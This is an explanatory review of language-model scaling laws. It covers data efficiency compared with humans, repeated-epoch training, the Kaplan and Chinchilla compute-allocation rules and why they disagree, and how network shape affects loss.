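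Kokotajlo's test case was the names of people in his own circle, many of whom GPT-3 could identify. If it needed 10,000 mentions to identify someone, each name would have to appear once in every 30 million tokens of its training text, which seemed far too often. Many of the names got about 10,000 hits in a web search, and GPT-3 was trained on only part of the web, so he guessed that each name appeared perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in its training text. GPT-3 described Kokotajlo himself as a filmmaker, which is true of a better-known man with the same name.

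In reply, one commenter cited *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a privacy paper that recovered several strings that each occurred in only one training document, though repeatedly within it. The method looked for unusual strings, such as random-looking sequences of characters, so it could not show how well a model learns an ordinary fact from a single mention. Memorizing a string is also easier than using the information in it. Another commenter wanted to plant invented facts in the training text, such as that "ixlthubs" live in water, and test whether the model would then infer that they probably could not survive on land.

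Other replies compared GPT-3 with a human lifetime. One commenter said it had read more than a thousand times as much text as a person could. Estimates of human exposure vary, but they roughly agree with this:

- *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the words that a person has taken in by age 20 at between 30 million and 400 million.
- *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million for somebody of college age, but warns that the comparison may mislead, because people meet language in a rich setting and models get only the text.

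GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are roughly 210 billion words, or between 500 and 7,000 times as many.

Kokotajlo thought this comparison unfair to GPT-3. He estimated that a 20-year-old has read about 300 million tokens (ten hours a week at 500 tokens a minute) and heard another 150 million, but has also seen about 10^17 pixels. He lowered the last figure to 10^16 after someone pointed out that the eye compresses what it sends to the brain. He added that the brain is about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, and that larger networks are more sample-efficient. He considered the remaining human advantage mild and suggested that it might come mainly from size, though he did not yet trust this argument.

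A critic answered that if sights and sounds count as a person's training data, then walking and handling objects should count as performance, and people do both far better than models. Kokotajlo replied that nobody had trained a network the size of a brain on a lifetime of human experience, so nobody knew how well such a network would perform.

OpenAI's learning-curve formula allows a rough check on the part of Kokotajlo's argument about size. It implies that a network with a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need about a ninth as much text to reach GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats, and an infinitely large one about a twenty-fourth. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the measured range, so they should not be taken literally. A factor of nine could explain a mild human advantage, but not a thousandfold one. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on how much a person's other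 experience helps with language, which the scaling laws do not cover.

The law for data is even less encouraging. *The scaling inconsistency*, a LessWrong post, describes it as the lowest loss that even an arbitrarily large model could reach with a limited sample. For 300 million tokens, that loss is 3.16 nats, which a network of only about 24 million parameters would reach with ample text.

In another exchange on LessWrong, Kokotajlo questioned whether the allocation rules apply to brains. The rules minimize compute, whereas in evolution a larger brain and a longer childhood have separate drawbacks, including the risk that an animal dies during childhood before it reproduces. Natural selection might well have favoured a brain that is, by OpenAI's standard, much too large for the amount of experience it gets. The other participant thought the comparison was reasonable because evolution had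 probably favoured efficient use of compute as well. On Kokotajlo's view, humans would need little data because they use more compute to learn from it, which is the trade-off in the table above.

### Learning in training and learning from the prompt

The commenter who made the thousandfold comparison also said that GPT-3 was very inefficient at learning to predict text but, once trained, could pick up a new text task about as easily as a person. This distinction resolves part of the puzzle. The learning-curve formula covers only the training, since few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's parameters.

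The January paper contains some evidence about prompts. Within the 1,024-token window, the loss falls as a power law in a token's position, because the model has more preceding text to use when predicting later tokens. The loss falls faster over the early tokens in larger models, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that these models detect patterns from less context. LSTMs, an older type of network, matched Transformers on early tokens but not on later ones.

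Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, connects learning during training with learning from examples in the prompt. A network trained on many different problems builds up expectations about what problems are like, and these let it solve a new one from few examples. If so, the model needs few examples in the prompt because it was trained on so much text. A person who compares their own quick grasp of a new card game with GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens is counting all of the model's training but leaving out everything they had learned before the game.

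Fine-tuning lies between training from scratch and prompting. Someone replied to Kokotajlo that OpenAI's instructions for fine-tuning GPT-3 recommended at least 500 examples and only one or two passes over them for uses such as chatbots. Kokotajlo ended up unsure what people meant when they called AI less sample-efficient than humans. He guessed that GPT-3 could remember a fact after one or two mentions because remembering facts is part of predicting text, but that a really new skill would take a huge number of examples.

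### Children and small language models

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) compared children and language models exposed to similar amounts of language. The data on children came from vocabulary checklists that the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months had filled in at least three times. The language models used GPT-2's architecture and were trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard.

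Frank fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of the child's age. With an exponent of 1, each hour of listening would contribute equally, and doubling the age would double the odds. The fitted exponents ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across groups of children. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may say "ibex" the day after hearing it at the zoo.

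For the language models, the comparable exponent was about 1. Each increase in data removed a constant proportion of the remaining loss, as a power law would predict. This was also true when Frank trained separate models to completion on increasingly large samples, starting at half a million words.

The children's learning may accelerate partly because their brains process information faster as they mature, and partly because they use known words to work out new ones. The second resembles learning from a prompt, but Frank notes that language models usually gain this ability only after training on far more text than a child hears. The study relies on parents' reports and a statistical fit. It also varied the amount of text rather than the size of the network, so it leaves open Kokotajlo's idea that a much larger network would need less text. It does make it less likely that children and current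 models follow the same curve from different starting points.

### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs out of text can train on it again, and each pass is called an epoch. The learning-curve formula does not cover repeated text. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a rule for it in 2023, which Lovelace and colleagues describe. Under this rule, the first repetition is almost as useful as new text and each later one is less useful, so there is a limit to how much a network can gain from rereading the same text. Muennighoff's group had found that repeated text was nearly as valuable as new text for up to about four epochs.

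That rule cannot represent overfitting, where further training increases the test loss. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to a billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs, and found that larger networks overfit sooner. The simplest version of their correction adds a penalty proportional to the number of repetitions multiplied by N/U, where U is the number of different tokens available, so doubling the network's size N doubles the penalty for each repetition.

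One might conclude that scarce text calls for small networks. When Lovelace and colleagues trained the configuration that each formula recommended, the opposite happened. With 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the results were:

| Formula that chose the configuration | Parameters | Epochs | Test loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 formula, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
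| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The largest network learned most from the text, and it did so in the fewest passes.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same loss. Across models from 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value fell with more epochs, reaching one half after about four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models with 300 tokens per parameter.

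Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks tolerate less repetition, and Chai and Xiong trace the disagreement to what each study held fixed. When every network gets the same text, the best number of epochs falls from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at two billion, but it hardly changes when the text grows in proportion to the network.

Chai and Xiong, who used one training recipe throughout, also found a limit. With 500 million different tokens, a network of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs had the lowest predicted loss. Using more compute to enlarge the network or train for more epochs raised the predicted loss. Lovelace and colleagues had got good results with a far larger network on a collection of the same size, so the limit depends on how the network is trained.

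### Little text and unlimited compute

In 2020 text was cheap and compute was the main expense, as Caballero and Neal told their audience. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) expect text to become scarcer than compute. They cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute developers use for training quadruples. They therefore asked how low the loss could go if a model were trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute.

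With standard settings, larger networks soon stopped helping. A network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even though the researchers chose the best number of epochs for each. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero and so discourages a network from memorizing. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily with size:

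L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters

Larger networks did learn more from the same text once the training was suited to them. But according to the formula, going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many would lower the loss only slightly, by less than 0.04 nats.

Kim and colleagues did better with ensembles, in which several networks train separately and their predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Increasing both the number of networks and their size gave an estimated limit of 3.17 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best standard run. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. Without any extrapolation, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters performed as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.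 A single 300-million-parameter network that trained partly on text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so the final model does not have to be large.

Later work supports the main points. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens and found that the best weight decay rises with both network size and the number of epochs. An earlier method that kept weight decay fixed reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10^19 operations and did worse with more compute. By adjusting the settings and using ensembles, Baron and colleagues reached 3.27 nats with 10^19 operations and less than 3.20 with ten times as many.

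Weak training settings had also led researchers to wrong conclusions about other designs. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined reports that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words, get more from limited text than models that predict the next token. At 257 million parameters and with the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 nats against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the next-token model's was 3.42. The two were about level, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound.

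Xu and colleagues found that adding masking to ordinary training helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the text. The reduction in loss grew from 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Their theory is that masking works by making memorization harder, so the greater benefit to larger networks is indirect evidence that they memorize more when text is scarce.

In OpenAI's joint formula from January 2020, a larger network gets more out of the text it has and would also gain more from additional text. By the formula's fitted values, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.37 nats for a network of 72 million parameters and by 0.45 nats for one of 1.4 billion. The 2022 formula rules out this difference because it adds separate terms for model size and data, so the same increase in text lowers the loss equally at every size.

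Kokotajlo had heard from people in the field that existing techniques could make training several orders of magnitude more data-efficient than GPT-3's. Kim and colleagues improved data efficiency about fivefold by combining two old techniques, weight decay and ensembles. Their standard method already trained on the same text several times, so the gain would be larger compared with a single pass, as in most of GPT-3's training. Even so, a fivefold gain is small given that GPT-3 trained on 500 to 7,000 times as much text as a young adult has read.

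## How did developers use the results to size their models in 2020 and 2021?

OpenAI gave the January paper's allocation rule as the reason for GPT-3's unusual ratio of parameters to text, and other developers built models with similar ratios over the next two years. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that such models were far too large for the compute spent on them.

### Where the rule comes from

In the January learning-curve formula, the loss is the sum of a size term, (N_c/N)^0.077, and a steps term, (S_c/S)^0.76. Total compute is C = 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens. With C and B fixed, making the network 1% larger means training it for about 1% fewer steps, which shrinks the size term by 0.077% and increases the steps term by 0.76%. The loss is lowest when these two changes cancel, which happens when the steps term is about a tenth of the size term. The paper's advice to stop training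 about 10% above the final loss comes from this ratio.

To lower the loss by 1%, a developer has to lower both terms by 1%, which takes 14% more parameters and 1.3% more steps. The critical batch size also rises by about 5%. Multiplied together, these increases come to 21% more compute, and the parameters account for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. The best size therefore grows roughly as C^0.7, close to the C^0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. With ten times the compute, the best model has 5.4 times as many parameters and trains on 1.9 times as much text, in batches 1.7 times as large and over 7% more steps.

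"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that a network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A developer could therefore miss the best size by a wide margin with little effect on the loss.

### Train large, then compress

A month after the January paper, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) at Berkeley gave similar advice in *Train Large, Then Compress*, but they measured training in elapsed time rather than operations. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, on about 3.4 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and translation models on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences. Larger networks generally reached a given error sooner, even though each training step took longer. However, the widest translation network improved more slowly than the next widest.

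Because a large network also takes more computation to run, Li and colleagues proposed shrinking it after training. They trained RoBERTa networks of different sizes for the same time, a million seconds (about 12 days), and fine-tuned them on standard tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then compressed the networks by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, and by pruning, which sets the smallest parameters to zero. For most memory budgets, a large network compressed heavily was more accurate than a small one compressed lightly. Removing 30% to 40% of the parameters and storing the rest in 6 to 8 bits worked particularly well.

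The large networks had also taken fewer training steps, so they might have compressed well only because they were less fully trained. Li and colleagues checked this by compressing copies saved at different points in training. The loss of accuracy hardly depended on when a copy was saved, but it was much greater for small networks than for large ones.

### GPT-3's parameters and tokens

Brown and colleagues state in a caption that they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical" because of the scaling-law analysis. Their GPT-3 model with about 3 billion parameters and RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million, each used roughly 50 petaflop-days of training compute.

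However, OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly for GPT-3. In the January fits, the best size for training with very small batches is 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73 parameters, where C is compute in petaflop-days. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as much compute to reach the same loss, so GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days count as 1,820 in the formula. This gives about 310 billion parameters, and GPT-3's compute would be enough to train a model of that size on about 170 billion tokens. OpenAI instead trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

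The recommendation is only approximate. GPT-3 was trained in batches of 3.2 million tokens, but the January paper's formula gives a critical batch size of about 15 million tokens at GPT-3's loss. Adjusting for this difference raises the recommended model size to about 450 billion parameters, though Kaplan and colleagues had little confidence in their batch-size formula at losses that low. The January paper also estimates the amount of training text in a second way, with a constant twice as large, which gives about 280 billion tokens. That is close to what OpenAI used, but training a 310-billion-parameter model on that much text would have exceeded the compute budget by two thirds.

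The departure from the rule did little harm, according to the January formula. A network at 56% of the best size needs about 23% more compute to reach the same loss, or ends up with about 1% higher loss on the same compute.

OpenAI also trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, got 2,400 tokens per parameter, and the largest got 1.7. Using the same amount of text made the sizes easy to compare, but the rule would have assigned each model a different amount. OpenAI wasn't short of text either, since it had collected about 500 billion tokens. It went through less than half of its filtered web pages but repeated WebText2 and Wikipedia about three times because it considered them better.

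### Did other developers follow the rule?

The table uses the parameter (N) and token (D) counts that DeepMind published in 2022 and calculates each model's compute as 6ND. The last two columns show the results for that compute under the January rule, at the critical batch size, and under the later ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size by the January 2020 rule | Best size at 20 tokens per parameter |
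|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 310 billion | 51 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 320 billion | 52 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 440 billion | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 650 billion | 85 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 170 billion | 34 billion |

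All five models are smaller than the January rule recommends for their compute. The amounts of text do not follow the rule either. Megatron-Turing NLG's developers used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3's. Under the rule, they would also have used 1.3 times as much text, but they used 10% less.

Developers seem more likely to have copied these numbers from GPT-3 than to have calculated them separately from the formula. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, supports this reading. It attributes the common figure of about 300 billion tokens to both the January paper and GPT-3's training setup. For Gopher this is close to a first-hand account, because DeepMind built the model and Jack Rae, the first author of the Gopher paper, also worked on the 2022 study. For the other companies' models it is an outside judgement. Porian, Wortsman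 and colleagues (2024) agree with it in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, where they write that the January law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

Developers had other reasons to build large models. Hoffmann and colleagues note that increasing model size had so far kept improving the best results, and describe a "race to train larger and larger models." The word "race" suggests rivalry, but it is weak evidence that any particular company chose its model's size for prestige.

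According to Kaplan and colleagues, hardware constraints had usually led researchers to train smaller networks for longer than was efficient. Software such as DeepSpeed relaxed those constraints, and Microsoft and Nvidia used it with a similar system, Megatron, to train their 530-billion-parameter model. The available machines and time still fixed the total budget, and developers had to decide how to divide it.

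Developers probably followed the January paper in using additional compute mainly to train larger models, and copied the number of training tokens from GPT-3.

### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best allocation in three ways:

- They trained each size for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
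- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. The loss first fell and then rose with size, and the researchers fitted a parabola to locate the lowest point. The best size grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses and calculated the best split from it. The best size grew as C^0.46.

All three exponents are close to one half, so parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use roughly 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text, whereas the January rule gave 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. Two other collections gave similar results, with exponents of 0.50 for filtered web text and 0.53 for computer code.

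DeepMind then tested the rules against each other. For 10^21 operations, the January rule gave a size of 4.7 billion parameters and the new one gave 2.9 billion. It trained networks of about those sizes with that much compute each, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

The larger test was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind compared it with Gopher, which has four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text. DeepMind calculated that the two used the same compute, although the 6ND estimate is 17% higher for Chinchilla.

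| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, average over 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| LAMBADA, guessing the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on all but four of the BIG-bench tasks. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on nearly every test where DeepMind could compare the two.

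The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a newer version of the training algorithm, which lowers the loss by itself, and a slightly different vocabulary. It was also trained on more text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. DeepMind acknowledged that it had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales. Still, DeepMind had predicted from smaller experiments that a model of Chinchilla's proportions would perform better, and it did so by a wide margin.

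### What GPT-3's budget could have bought

DeepMind's first method puts the best use of GPT-3's compute at about 50 billion parameters and just over a trillion tokens. OpenAI would have needed around 4 trillion tokens and at least 12 times the compute to justify 175 billion parameters.

DeepMind's fitted formula originally gave 31 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens for GPT-3's compute budget. DeepMind had reported implausibly narrow uncertainty intervals for this method, only 0.001 wide for the exponent. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and questioned those intervals. Their corrected constants give 53 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens for the same budget, close to the result of DeepMind's first method.

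The same constants imply that GPT-3's loss was only 0.016 nats, or less than 1%, above the lowest achievable with its compute budget. With the best split between model size and training data, reaching that loss would have taken about 60% of the compute. DeepMind's correction cut the recommended size for GPT-3's budget to about a sixth, from 310 billion to 50 billion parameters, but the expected improvement in loss was small.

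The gain in running costs was much larger, because a model with 50 billion parameters needs less than a third as much computation per token as GPT-3 and fits on fewer machines. Small differences in loss can also come with noticeable differences in ability. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss only about 0.026 nats below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

### Why did the two rules disagree?

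Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind blamed OpenAI's schedule for changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. In the January paper's standard runs, the rate rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero by the end. OpenAI's researchers often estimated the result of a shorter run by reading the loss partway through a long one. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. DeepMind showed that a schedule more than about 25% longer than the run noticeably worsens the result, and argued that OpenAI's method had made training on less text look worse than it was.

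The harm is real, but DeepMind did not show that it changes the best allocation. Other researchers have since tested this and found little effect.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, proposed that OpenAI's and DeepMind's results differed mainly because of how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embeddings, while DeepMind included them. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings double the parameter count of a network with about 10 million other parameters, but add less than 4% to one with 1.5 billion. The count without embeddings therefore rises faster than the total as networks grow, which makes the best size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

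They tested whether this was enough to explain the gap by using DeepMind's formula to simulate 20 networks across OpenAI's range of sizes, counting parameters as OpenAI had. The best size grew with compute, C, as C^0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and as C^0.78 with the corrected ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five real networks with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

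Porian and colleagues tested more causes on larger networks. They reproduced OpenAI's result, then changed the experiment one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs and networks of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that OpenAI had measured before adjusting for batch size, which is even further from one half than the published 0.73.

| Change to the experiment | Exponent on Reddit-linked pages | Exponent on general web text |
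|---|---|---|
| None (reproduction of OpenAI's setup) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer and the embeddings out of its compute count. Counting this way missed about 10% of the computation for the largest networks in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest.

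For every network, OpenAI raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens of training. This warm-up was often at least as long as the best training length for a small network, so small networks had to be trained on extra text to complete it. As a result, the estimated best amount of text was too high at low compute and grew too slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each network as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

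OpenAI's fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because it left the small networks only a few hundred training steps. Once Porian and colleagues had tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting for each network size, their results matched DeepMind's rule. For Chinchilla's compute, they recommended a size within 15% of Chinchilla's. They did this without lowering the learning rate at the end of training, which is strong evidence against DeepMind's explanation. Pearce and Song also found that changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference, and in their small experiment the effect was the opposite of what DeepMind's explanation predicts.

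DeepMind's explanation has nevertheless lasted in modified form. In 2026, van Duijn and colleagues attributed the January rule to extrapolation from the early part of training. This is partly right, since the long warm-up did distort that part, but it leaves out the counting error that both 2024 studies found.

The two studies reach different conclusions about how much the counting error explains. Pearce and Song think it accounts for most of the gap, which is plausible if one starts from the adjusted exponent of 0.73. But the networks they actually trained were tiny, and they did not notice the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly OpenAI's scale and reproduced both of its exponents, so their account is more complete. When they kept the tuned settings but restored the old warm-up and again left the last layer uncounted, they got an adjusted exponent of 0.72.

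All these errors shrink as networks grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the computation, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and the exact settings matter less. Errors in the smallest networks partly produced the trend OpenAI measured, and OpenAI extended that trend to sizes where the causes of those errors no longer applied.

The same experiments help explain why the January paper predicted GPT-3's loss well but recommended the wrong size. The long warm-up and large batches made the loss of small networks too high, and leaving the last layer out of the count made their compute too low. Porian and colleagues found that these errors nearly cancelled in the plot of loss against compute, perhaps by coincidence, but not in the plot of best size against compute.

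### Why nobody noticed for two years

Developers could not easily have found the mistake by comparing the large models of 2020 and 2021. Four of the five models in the table, and every model in the GPT-3 family, were trained on between 270 billion and 300 billion tokens. Their final losses showed that larger models did better with about the same amount of text, but not how much a smaller model would have improved with more.

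Fitting a law to models with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters creates a related problem, which Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyse. Suppose that every model in an experiment gets k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN, and that the exponents α and β are equal. DeepMind's formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α) / N^α

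The data then determine only the sum in brackets. A large A with a small B fits as well as the reverse, although the two imply very different benefits from extra text. Real exponents are close enough to equal that the estimates remain very uncertain.

Kricheli and colleagues derived a test that researchers can apply to an experiment before training any models. Of 24 published experiments, 11 passed and 13 failed, including three that failed because they used only one ratio of tokens to parameters. DeepMind's experiment passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. Most of the failures were mild, and Kricheli and colleagues consider those fits usable but imprecise about the split between model size and training text. They also trained about 1,900 small networks with 5 million to 77 million parameters. Varying model size and the amount of text independently gave better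 predictions of new results in 97% of comparisons.

### Which formula extrapolates best?

At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined DeepMind's formula with OpenAI's joint formula from 2020:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. With any other value, the benefit of extra text depends on the network's size, as it does in OpenAI's formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both versions to two sets of training runs, one from earlier researchers and one of their own, then used the fits to predict the losses of runs they had held back.

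| Held-back runs | DeepMind's formula, average error | Meta's formula, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Larger networks, earlier data | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| More text, earlier data | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Both at once, earlier data | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Larger networks, Meta's data | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| More text, Meta's data | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Both at once, Meta's data | 5.2% | 0.7% |

Errors of 1% or 2% matter because the calculated difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was only about 1.3%. DeepMind's formula was least accurate for networks trained on very little or very much text for their size. Meta's formula was clearly better in most tests, but on the earlier data it was hardly better in the hardest test, which covered runs with both larger networks and more text. That test contained only seven runs, and the corresponding test on Meta's data contained only three.

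Meta's formula leads to the same kind of allocation as DeepMind's, so these results do not support a return to the January rule. But the recommended ratio depends on the fitted constants, and small differences in the exponents add up over a long extrapolation. Videau and colleagues found that the ratios from the two formulas differ by a factor of 100 at the compute of today's largest models. They report that their formula follows the measured ratios more closely, but those measurements come from much smaller models.

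### How developers choose today

Leading laboratories mostly avoid such long extrapolations in two dimensions. According to Videau and colleagues, they typically choose a ratio of tokens to parameters, train a series of small models at that ratio and fit a single curve of loss against compute. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its method in 2024. The curve predicts the loss of the next model trained at that ratio, but it cannot show whether another ratio would be better.

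As van Duijn and colleagues explain, developers train small models well past 20 tokens per parameter to save on running costs. Under the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users, which is fewer than it was trained on.

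Li and colleagues wanted to reduce running costs by compressing a large model after training. Overtraining reduces them by starting with a small model, and developers can combine the two methods. The best ratio of training data to model size depends on how heavily a developer expects people to use the model, which no scaling law can predict.

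## Does the shape of the network matter?

After choosing the number of parameters, a developer still has to decide how to arrange them. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the layer below. The number of layers is the network's depth. Between layers, the network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the network's width. The aspect ratio is the width divided by the depth.

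In the standard design, depth and width together determine the parameter count:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The 12 comes from adding up the parameters in one layer. Attention, which fetches information from earlier tokens, uses four tables of width × width numbers. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers to four times the width and shrinks it again, using two tables of 4 × width² numbers each. The total is 12 × width² per layer, so doubling the depth doubles N, while doubling the width quadruples it.

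### OpenAI's test

Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed and varied one feature of the shape at a time. For example, when they added layers, they made the network narrower to compensate. The loss changed by only a few percent, even when the aspect ratio varied by a factor of 40. In their most extreme example, they compared a network of 6 layers with one of 48 layers, the shape of the largest GPT-2.

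| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | N by the formula | Embedding parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,288 | 715 | 1.32 billion | 220 million |
| 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1.47 billion | 82 million |

After a correction for the small difference in N, the 6-layer network came within 3% of the other's loss.

This difference is small compared with the effect of scale in the same experiments, but it could matter to somebody paying for a training run. The January law for parameters predicts a 3% higher loss for a network with about a third fewer parameters. By the compute law, making up the difference would take about 80% more compute.

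Depth also had no visible effect on how well networks of about 1.5 billion parameters predicted other kinds of text. The one exception was a 12-layer network that overfitted a collection of internet books. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a deep Transformer might behave like an ensemble of shallower ones, as other researchers had proposed for image networks, but they did not test this.

If shape hardly affects the loss, developers can choose it to suit their hardware. A wide network is easier to divide among many processors than a deep one, because the work within a layer can be split up but the layers must be computed in order.

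### Where the result stops applying

The January paper makes the claim only for shapes "within reasonable limits". Networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme ratios of depth to width did not follow the trend. The researchers left one-layer networks out of their compute fit because the step from one layer to two produced a visible lump in the data.

The result also depends on leaving out the embedding parameters. When these were included, networks of the same total size appeared to do much better or worse depending on their number of layers. This is because two networks with the same total can have very different numbers of parameters in their layers. Embeddings take about 51,000 parameters for each unit of width, however many layers there are. They make up 94% of the total in a network with 2 layers and a width of 128, compared with 5% in the 48-layer network above.

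The paper's comparison with LSTMs sets a more important limit. An LSTM stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory instead of accessing them directly, as a Transformer does. OpenAI trained both on the same text with the same context window, and compared networks with equal numbers of non-embedding parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens as well as the Transformers only near the start of the window, where there was little earlier text to use.

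OpenAI also tested recurrent Transformers, which use the same parameters in several layers. Their loss was slightly lower than that of ordinary Transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly higher for the same compute, since reusing a parameter takes extra computation. Parameter count therefore did not fully predict the loss, even among close relatives of the Transformer.

### A narrow reading and a broad one

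Read narrowly, these experiments show that depth, width and similar settings matter little within the ordinary Transformer. The LSTM results contradict the broader reading that any reasonable architecture would do as well at the same size.

Early readers mostly kept to the narrow interpretation. The *Alignment Newsletter* reported that the loss depends "weakly on model shape", and its summary of the 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues said it made no real difference whether a network grew in width or depth. *GPT NeoX 20B*, EleutherAI's paper on its large open model, kept the condition "within a wide range", though it called the width-to-depth ratio one of several "architecture details" with minimal effect.

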